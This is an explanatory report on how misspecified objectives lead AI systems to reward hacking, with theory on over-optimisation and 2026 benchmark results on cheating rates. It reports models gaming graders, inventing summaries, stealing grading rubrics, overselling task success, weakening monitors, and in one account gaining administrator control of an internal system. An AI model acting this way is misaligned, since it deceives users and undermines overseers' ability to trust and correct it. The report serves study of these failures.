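# How AI developers should weigh the risk of misspecified objectives against continued capability progress

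## Misspecified objectives and the decisions a developer makes

A misspecified objective is a goal given to an AI system that differs from what the developer or user actually wants. Such gaps are common because training needs a score that people or software can compute repeatedly, and few human aims come in that form, so developers train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. A model can learn to pass the tests without writing code that works.

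Developers cannot easily drop the kind of training that creates the risk of misspecified objectives, because it also supplies much of the recent progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from work done after the first stage of training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. The work after the first stage includes reinforcement learning, in which a scored objective shapes behaviour directly. The question for developers is therefore whether and how they can take the risk seriously and still build more capable systems.

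### How a model is made and where objectives enter

Developers begin making a general-purpose model with pretraining, in which they gather and clean a very large collection of text, images and other data, and train a neural network to predict it. The network consists of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Bengio and colleagues report that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. Prediction is itself a stand-in objective, since hardly anyone wants a machine that only continues internet text. Developers rely on the next stage of training to make the base model useful.

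In that stage, called post-training, developers combine several methods. These include supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human feedback, either directly from people who judge the outputs or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict those judgements. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check on the answer. A task and the software that scores attempts at it are together called a training environment. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then connect the model to tools, filters and an interface, deploy the system, and keep updating it.

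A designer can misspecify an objective in more than one place. One is the reward, the number that RL increases, which the designer can attach to the wrong event. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave an agent points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks without finishing the race. Another is the grader, which produces the number and can score wrongly even when the designer has picked the right event. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which also recounts the boat example, describes an agent that human judges were supposed to reward for grasping an object. It learned to fool them by hovering between the object and the camera.

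Written instructions can also misspecify an objective. AI agents, which act through tools such as a web browser, often receive their goals from users in ordinary language. A user who asks only that all the tests pass has specified a proxy for working code, just as a developer does by rewarding passed tests in training. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, but habits learned in training still affect how the model follows it.

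### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way its designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In one case from the collection of Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Motive is not part of the definition, so this counts even if the agent was not trying to deceive anyone.

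It is hard to judge whether an AI system's solution is what its designer intended. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, surprised human experts with a pivotal move against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the behavior of an agent that flipped a block over instead of stacking it, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Whether a surprising solution is ingenious or a hack depends on what the designer wanted, and designers often don't write that down until something goes wrong.

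Some researchers use the term "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. The broader definition is more useful to developers because similar behaviour also occurs after training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of data-entry tasks in which one task file was empty, and told them that the grading script only loosely checked that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script, and invented a summary of a nonexistent article. All the frontier models they tested gamed at least some of the settings. During training, a high score for such an answer would reinforce the behaviour and make further fabrication more likely, whereas in use the harm is that someone has a false summary in their records.

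### Misuse, mistakes and wrongly learned goals

Many of the things that can go wrong with an AI system are unrelated to its objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for very capable AI, separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that no single person or system causes). Misspecified objectives belong under misalignment. In misuse, a person wants the harmful result and the system delivers it, so the developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities from that person. Restricting who may use a model does little to stop it from gaming its grader while working for a well-meaning user.

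Ordinary mistakes differ from hacks in how training affects them. A model that gets a sum wrong usually fails by both the measure and the developer's aim. Such a mistake lowers the model's score, so further training tends to remove it, whereas a hack raises the score and is strengthened by further training. An invented citation can be either, depending on whether the grader catches it or rewards it.

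A related but subtler problem is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the model still learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had worked just as well in training. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

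*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from incompetence by adding the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In the paper's running example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When given a partner that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and accumulated penalties, which shows that it had learned the wrong goal. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which shows only that it could no longer do the task.

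The distinction determines where a developer should look for the fault. The CoinRun reward needed no correction, and the fix was to train on more varied levels. The two problems are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, though. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so on that reading a coin that never moves is also a specification fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems, if its objective is imperfect and then generalises badly.

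### A harmless case: the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a developer's own account of how a small misspecification spread through the stages of training. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", gave the model standing instructions to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained its models in this style, using a reward as a proxy for it. The reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them. Investigators later compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score the versions with those words higher.

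RL optimized for this reward, and creature words became more frequent under the Nerdy instructions. They also became more frequent without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only in the Nerdy condition. OpenAI then reused model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of those answers contained the tic, and training on them made it even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

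OpenAI took months to find the cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained of an overfamiliar tone, and a check of verbal habits showed that "goblin" was up 175% and "gremlin" 52% in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not find that especially alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a breakdown by personality showed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

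Under the Nerdy instructions, the goblin mentions meet both parts of the test for reward hacking. Elsewhere they earned nothing from that reward, so "a habit that spread" describes them better. The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. OpenAI reports no comparison run that lacked only the Nerdy reward, so the explanation rests on the audit of scores and on the two rates rising together. The way the habit was discovered is less reassuring, because people noticed a funny word when no evaluation score had collapsed and no training metric had jumped. A tendency to overstate how much work is finished would be much harder to search for than a word, which is easy to count.

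### Early warnings

Concern about misspecified objectives dates back to at least 1960, when Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants. The machine wins on points by sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for us to interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered smaller-scale versions of the problem. They distinguished a wrong objective from a right one that is impractical to check often, and both from failures in the learning process. They illustrated reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot that might disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. By 2020, Krakovna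 and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, which they attributed to faults in the specification, not the learning algorithm. Because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, they concluded that specifying intent correctly can matter more as algorithms improve.

### Four decisions

If the risk from a misspecified objective can grow with capability, a developer has to weigh it more than once. Each assessment can affect whether the developer starts a training run, continues it, uses the model internally, or releases it.

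At the start, the developer chooses the data, environments and graders, and commits the money. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Evidence about the risk of misspecified objectives has to come mostly from earlier models, and it may be incomplete, as it was when GPT-5.5 went into training.

When something odd turns up during a training run, the developer has to decide whether to continue. Rogero recounts such a case at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. For over two months, models had exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company learned of this only when the activity caused a crash in early July. OpenAI revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the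 same system, shortly before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A patch closes one route but leaves in place whatever tendency the training has already reinforced. Patching the known exploit and continuing is still a natural choice, and perhaps often a sound one.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, can begin well before release. It provides evidence about how the model behaves. OpenAI's employees, for example, noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent. Internal deployment also creates risk, because the model may have access to the company's systems. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know particularly little about it, which leaves the developer largely alone in judging it.

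After releasing a model to customers or the public, a developer can still change the product if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download.

None of the four decisions has to be a plain yes or no, because the developer can also change the grader, restrict the model's access or narrow its use. Timing matters because evidence tends to improve from one decision to the next, while repair becomes harder. In the goblin case, correcting one reward at the outset might have been enough. By the time OpenAI knew which reward to correct, it also had to retire a personality, filter training data, and give a new model a written instruction not to talk about goblins.

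## Why stronger optimisation separates a measure from its aim

OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style caused trouble because reinforcement learning searched for whatever raised the score. It would have done little harm if the company had used it only to score a handful of answers. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much, or whether the loss will be small or ruinous. Several mathematical models give partial answers, which differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about the error in the measure.

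### Selecting for error

Suppose every answer a model might give has a true value V, and its proxy score is V plus an error X. A developer who picks high-scoring answers selects partly for value and partly for lucky error. If V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), they contribute equally to the spread of scores and so, on average, to any high score. An answer that scores t therefore has an expected true value of t/2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for the normal case, in which the expected share of the score that comes from V is V's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had a variance of 3, an answer that scores t would have an expected true value of t/4.

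In this model, answers are worse than their scores indicate, and the gap grows with the score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. If every proxy worked like this, a developer could optimise as hard as the budget allowed and discount the final score.

The reassuring conclusion depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is independent of it and has a sufficiently lighter tail. It proves that as selection on the proxy gets stronger, the expected true value approaches the average the developer would get by picking answers at random.

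A made-up grader shows why. Let true value follow the standard normal distribution again, and let the grader score nearly every answer correctly. One answer in 10,000, good or bad, triggers a bug that adds 100 points. If the developer keeps only answers that score above 3, their average true value is about 3.1, because good answers far outnumber lucky ones. With a cutoff of 4 the average drops to about 1.0, and with a cutoff of 5 to about 0.01. Hardly any real answers are that good, so almost everything that passes does so because of the bug. (An error capped at 100 isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range it has the same effect.)

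Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, harder selection raises expected true value without limit. The effect of harder selection therefore depends heavily on how often the grader's errors are enormous, which is hard to learn from its average accuracy.

Developers often try to contain the problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. They usually measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the models are identical. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time, very rarely give an answer with an extremely high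 score, and so achieve an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence. They claim only that the penalty doesn't rule out such a model, not that training would usually find it.

The same researchers examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, by scoring tens of thousands of text sequences. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains in reward, and these required a very large KL divergence. The results are reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about the graders in current training environments. The hopeful theorem also requires error and value to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice.

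Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed outcome but not reward hacking. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no extreme scores, but if honest solutions to a very hard task are rarer than exploits, most passes will still come from exploits.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation increases. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

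They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks its favourite. Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n the curve fits a simple formula:

true reward = d(a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and true reward is measured as a gain over that model. The constant a sets how quickly true reward improves at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's faults offset that improvement.

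With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and the gain falls to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the developer would have done better not to optimise. For best-of-n, d depends only on the number of answers, so the table can show how many answers each distance requires.

| Distance d | Answers written per question (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
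| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

These constants only illustrate the arithmetic, and the last two rows are far outside the range the researchers tested. They proposed the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results at n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

For reinforcement learning the formula becomes d(a − b·log d), with different constants. The subtracted term grows more slowly with distance, but reinforcement learning also moves the model much further for the same improvement. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the distance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward available at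 a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The t/2 model cannot produce a curve that turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

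*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported over-optimisation in *direct alignment* methods too, although these train a language model on preference data without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts used in place of true reward, the reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, and its typical prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

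The role of data was unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on true reward that grows with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the budget exceeds that logarithm, the data can't reliably guide further optimisation. They tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward followed the predicted shape closely, although a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy models about equally well.

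For a developer, the law means that more data allows more optimisation, but each further gain requires much more data. In the theoretical version, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The experiments are limited, like the earlier ones, by their use of a reward model to supply all the labels. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, without training a new policy (the model being optimised). These curves are therefore not a reliable guide to the exact stopping point for a production model. Across several set-ups, however, true reward has stopped improving while the proxy still had room to rise.

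### Objectives that leave something out

In all of these models the proxy is a noisy estimate of everything that matters, but a proxy can also measure some things perfectly and ignore others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case with a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective.

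Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement, which the proxy measures, helps at first because the designer had too little of both. The total reaches 20 when every attribute is at 5. But the proxy keeps rising beyond that point, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

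In this version the damage is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases without such a comfortable floor. It holds that any fixed objective that omits something valued will eventually push true utility below any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
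- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with rising costs, are the typical reason.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The robot keeps optimising the same objective towards its limit.

In practice, the assumption about competing resources deserves the most scrutiny. A coding agent can write faster programs without making anything else worse, but if it gains speed by deleting safety checks, it makes the trade-off described in the theorem. The assumption of a fixed objective is easier to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes as they were, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does, and that a person can get steady improvement by updating the objective regularly, provided the robot doesn't waste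 resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. Both remedies are demanding because a designer who forgot to mention an attribute may not know that it needs protecting, and the updates help only if the robot doesn't interfere with them.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

A developer might hope to find a simplified objective that is always safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this kind of safety by defining a proxy and a true reward as *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

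They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, and rooms can't be partly cleaned, the pair is unhackable because giving up the kitchen to gain a counted room never lowers the true total. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

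Even the safe version fails once the robot can randomise which rooms it cleans. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else. The proxy and true rewards both average 0.5. Now suppose it cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy reward drops to 0.4 while the true reward rises to 1.4, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens under very general conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem: if the available policies include every small variation around some policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or at least one rates them all equally. A proxy that ranks policies identically to the true reward is as good as the true reward, and one that rates them all equally is useless for training. Useful unhackable proxies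 do exist for a finite list of policies, under a mild condition that the 2026 paper adds as a correction. But training can adjust a neural network's weights by tiny amounts, so the finite case gives developers little reassurance.

The theorem is easy to over-interpret because it counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two possible policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves true reward below the reference policy's.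 This is closer to a developer's concern about whether training will leave the model worse than the one the company already has.

### A proxy that passes inspection

A proxy can look sound on ordinary outputs and still fail this looser test. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example of a model that answers a prompt in one of three ways. It gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a hack 2% of the time. Their chances of being truly acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model's overall acceptance rate is 0.743.

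The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to true acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the hack has in abundance. It scores the good answer 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the hack 0.64. On the untrained model's outputs, the reward still correlates positively with acceptability because good answers outscore mediocre ones and the hack is rare, so it would probably pass an audit of typical answers.

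Preference training multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, and a weaker KL penalty makes that growth steeper. With a moderate penalty (0.035 in the units of the example), the good answer's share rises to about 92% and the hack's to only 7%, so true acceptance improves to about 0.86. With a penalty of 0.005, the hack's share rises to 69% and true acceptance falls to about 0.55. As the penalty approaches zero, true acceptance approaches 0.4.

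The same reward therefore produces a better or worse model depending on how hard the developer optimises. A margin of only 0.02 between the hack and the good answer is enough to cause this. Gans also proves that when the reward equals true acceptability, this kind of training never makes the model worse, however weak the penalty. The example shows that harm is possible, but not how common such rewards are, because its numbers could be chosen freely.

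### Does greater capability make the problem worse?

These results apply when the proxy stays fixed and the optimisation increases. A more capable generation of models usually changes both, so the results don't show that more capable models must be more dangerous, or that developers should therefore stop building them.

Some of the changes help. Larger reward models were more robust in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so a developer who uses better models as graders may be able to optimise further before true reward falls. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback can also help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining add an amount proportional to log k to the final true reward. A more capable model might also understand an instruction's intent better, which could reduce the harm from careless wording, but none of these theorems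 or curves tests this. Better understanding would not be enough by itself, because a model may know what the user wants while training still rewards something else.

Some effects of stronger optimisation widen the gap between a measure and its aim, above all the ability to find the intricate loopholes that Krakovna and colleagues warned about. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and true reward, with true reward peaking at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. This is mild evidence against the idea that size alone makes over-optimisation worse. But they tried only two sizes, and they considered neither model powerful enough to manipulate its grader deliberately. They expect that their scaling laws may break down once models can do so, and current agents that read their own grading scripts are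 much closer to that point than the models of 2022 were.

So the direction of the effect depends on whether the proxy improves faster than the search for its faults, and theory alone can't settle that. Theory does support the narrower policy that a developer shouldn't increase optimisation against a grader merely because the training score is still rising. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a separate gold model. A developer needs a similar check that the training process doesn't optimise, such as careful human review of a sample of the work. The developer also needs to run this check often, because Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which true reward rose alongside the proxy and then collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising.

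## How often current models exploit their objectives

Theory doesn't settle whether better models exploit their objectives more often, so developers have to measure it. Published exploitation rates for 2026 models range from below 1% to above 90%, and the same model can score near either extreme depending on the task. Much of this variation comes from how hard the testers made it to complete the task honestly, what they told the model, and what they counted as cheating.

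### What reinforcement learning adds

The eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built include tasks other than programming. In one, a customer-service agent should give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the gaming rate is how much more often it omits the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In the programming settings, one test expects a wrong answer, so any program that passes every test has gamed the task. The researchers ran the sales prompt 100 times for each result and used 80 programming problems. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average gaming rate, and two of Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest.

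Their most useful result for a developer is that models gamed their objectives more often after RL on reasoning tasks. They compared four pairs of models with downloadable weights, in which the second model was produced from the first by this kind of training. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms (a 100% rise would take a rate from 10% to 20%). The starting model in the pair with the smallest rise had already been trained on reasoning written by other reasoning models. Without that pair, the smallest rise is 56%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the RL training used code.

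This is better evidence than a ranking of unrelated models because each pair shares a starting point, but it still doesn't separate willingness to cheat from ability. The models without RL training often struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, so they may have lacked the skills to cheat, such as using a command line. The researchers also couldn't see the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they can't say how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

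Extra reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in the comparison gamed their objectives more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

### Planted shortcuts

Those models date mostly from 2025. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents in ten categories of work. In most of its tasks, the agent is expected to work honestly, a planted clue points to a way to cheat, and a specific act counts as cheating. In one task, the agent plays a tournament round in which contestants use visual evidence to work out where someone took a photograph. The photograph's metadata points to a file containing the reference coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read that file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

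Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were in between, at 46% and 47%. These averages weight the ten categories equally and hide large differences between them. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories, but in 62% of its attempts at open mathematical problems it tried to access a planted file that claimed to contain a proof. Astra never cheated on drawing or software tasks but always cheated on tests of rote computation. In a separate run, after seven of its protein designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened it in the next action.

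Phan and colleagues wanted the tasks to look solvable, because an agent given an obviously broken task may reasonably try to repair it. But in several categories, honest work cannot succeed. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. The writing grader passes only text that matches, or nearly matches, another candidate's piece. The rates therefore describe agents that keep failing while a shortcut is available, so they are a poor estimate of how often the same agents cheat in ordinary use.

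They also depend on a few words in the prompt. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders and ran four of the agents again:

| Agent | Original prompt | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |

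Reminders did much less in an earlier experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. According to figures Rogero reproduces from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. The tasks differ too much to show how far models have improved, but Astra's drop suggests that a developer can now prevent a good deal of cheating with little effort, at least in some models.

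The drop also means that a test with an explicit prohibition can underestimate cheating in normal use, where few users think to list what is forbidden. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got large reductions by naming the exact exploit in the instructions, but they point out that a developer rarely knows every exploit in advance. Telling models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve required less foresight and reduced fabrication to below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. A similar way to opt out worked less well in the programming settings.

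The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can affect a model's behavior as much as the prompt does. Muse Spark's average on CheatBench, excluding one category, rose from 41.6% in Meta's harness to 96.6% in a general-purpose one. Astra's average barely changed. If a developer tests a model in one harness and ships it in another, the test results may therefore not reflect how the shipped model behaves.

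### Harder tasks and stricter rules

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, gives one of the highest rates for a single model. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, and tried several elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The figure includes failed hacks and comes from an early version of one task set, which is a narrow basis for judging a model.

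*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require a series of tool operations. The tasks offer shortcuts similar to ones an office worker might meet, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata, or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. Some tasks stand alone and others form chains, with longer chains representing longer jobs. Rogero highlights the finding that models that don't hack the standard tasks may start hacking again on harder variants, and adds that METR found something similar in 2026. The absence of hacking on last year's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't hack when given harder work.

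The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in tests that require hacking. A model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system, and it cheats if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, for instance by attacking the evaluation software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, much smaller than for most categories of CheatBench. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used as a monitor may have missed some cases.

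### An independent league table

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Gray Swan's own announcement differs slightly, putting the best OpenAI and Anthropic models between 0.7% and 9.5% and listing GPT-6 Astra without mentioning version 6.2.

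One hack in 25 runs would be a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated runs or some form of partial scoring. Repeated runs make the estimate for those 25 scenarios more precise, but they don't show how often hacks would occur in other scenarios.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its clients, and notes that co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, though not the one for reward hacking. These ties are a reason to want the result confirmed by someone who sells nothing to the companies in the table. They don't show that the ranking is biased, and Google and xAI did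 badly despite being clients.

CheatBench partly confirms these results. Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in both sets of results, and Opus 5.5 scores far below the other two in both. Grok and Gemini switch order, and all three rates are lower in Gray Swan's tracker. The large gap between Opus 5.5 and the others is therefore probably real, but the exact percentages depend on the test.

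### Ordinary use

All of these figures come from situations that testers built. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce instead examined transcripts of real coding sessions, and Rogero summarises the results. Transluce looked for "overselling", which means lying about whether a task succeeded, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening the processes that monitor or review the work. Both were common, and Transluce judged nearly 2% to be severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential.

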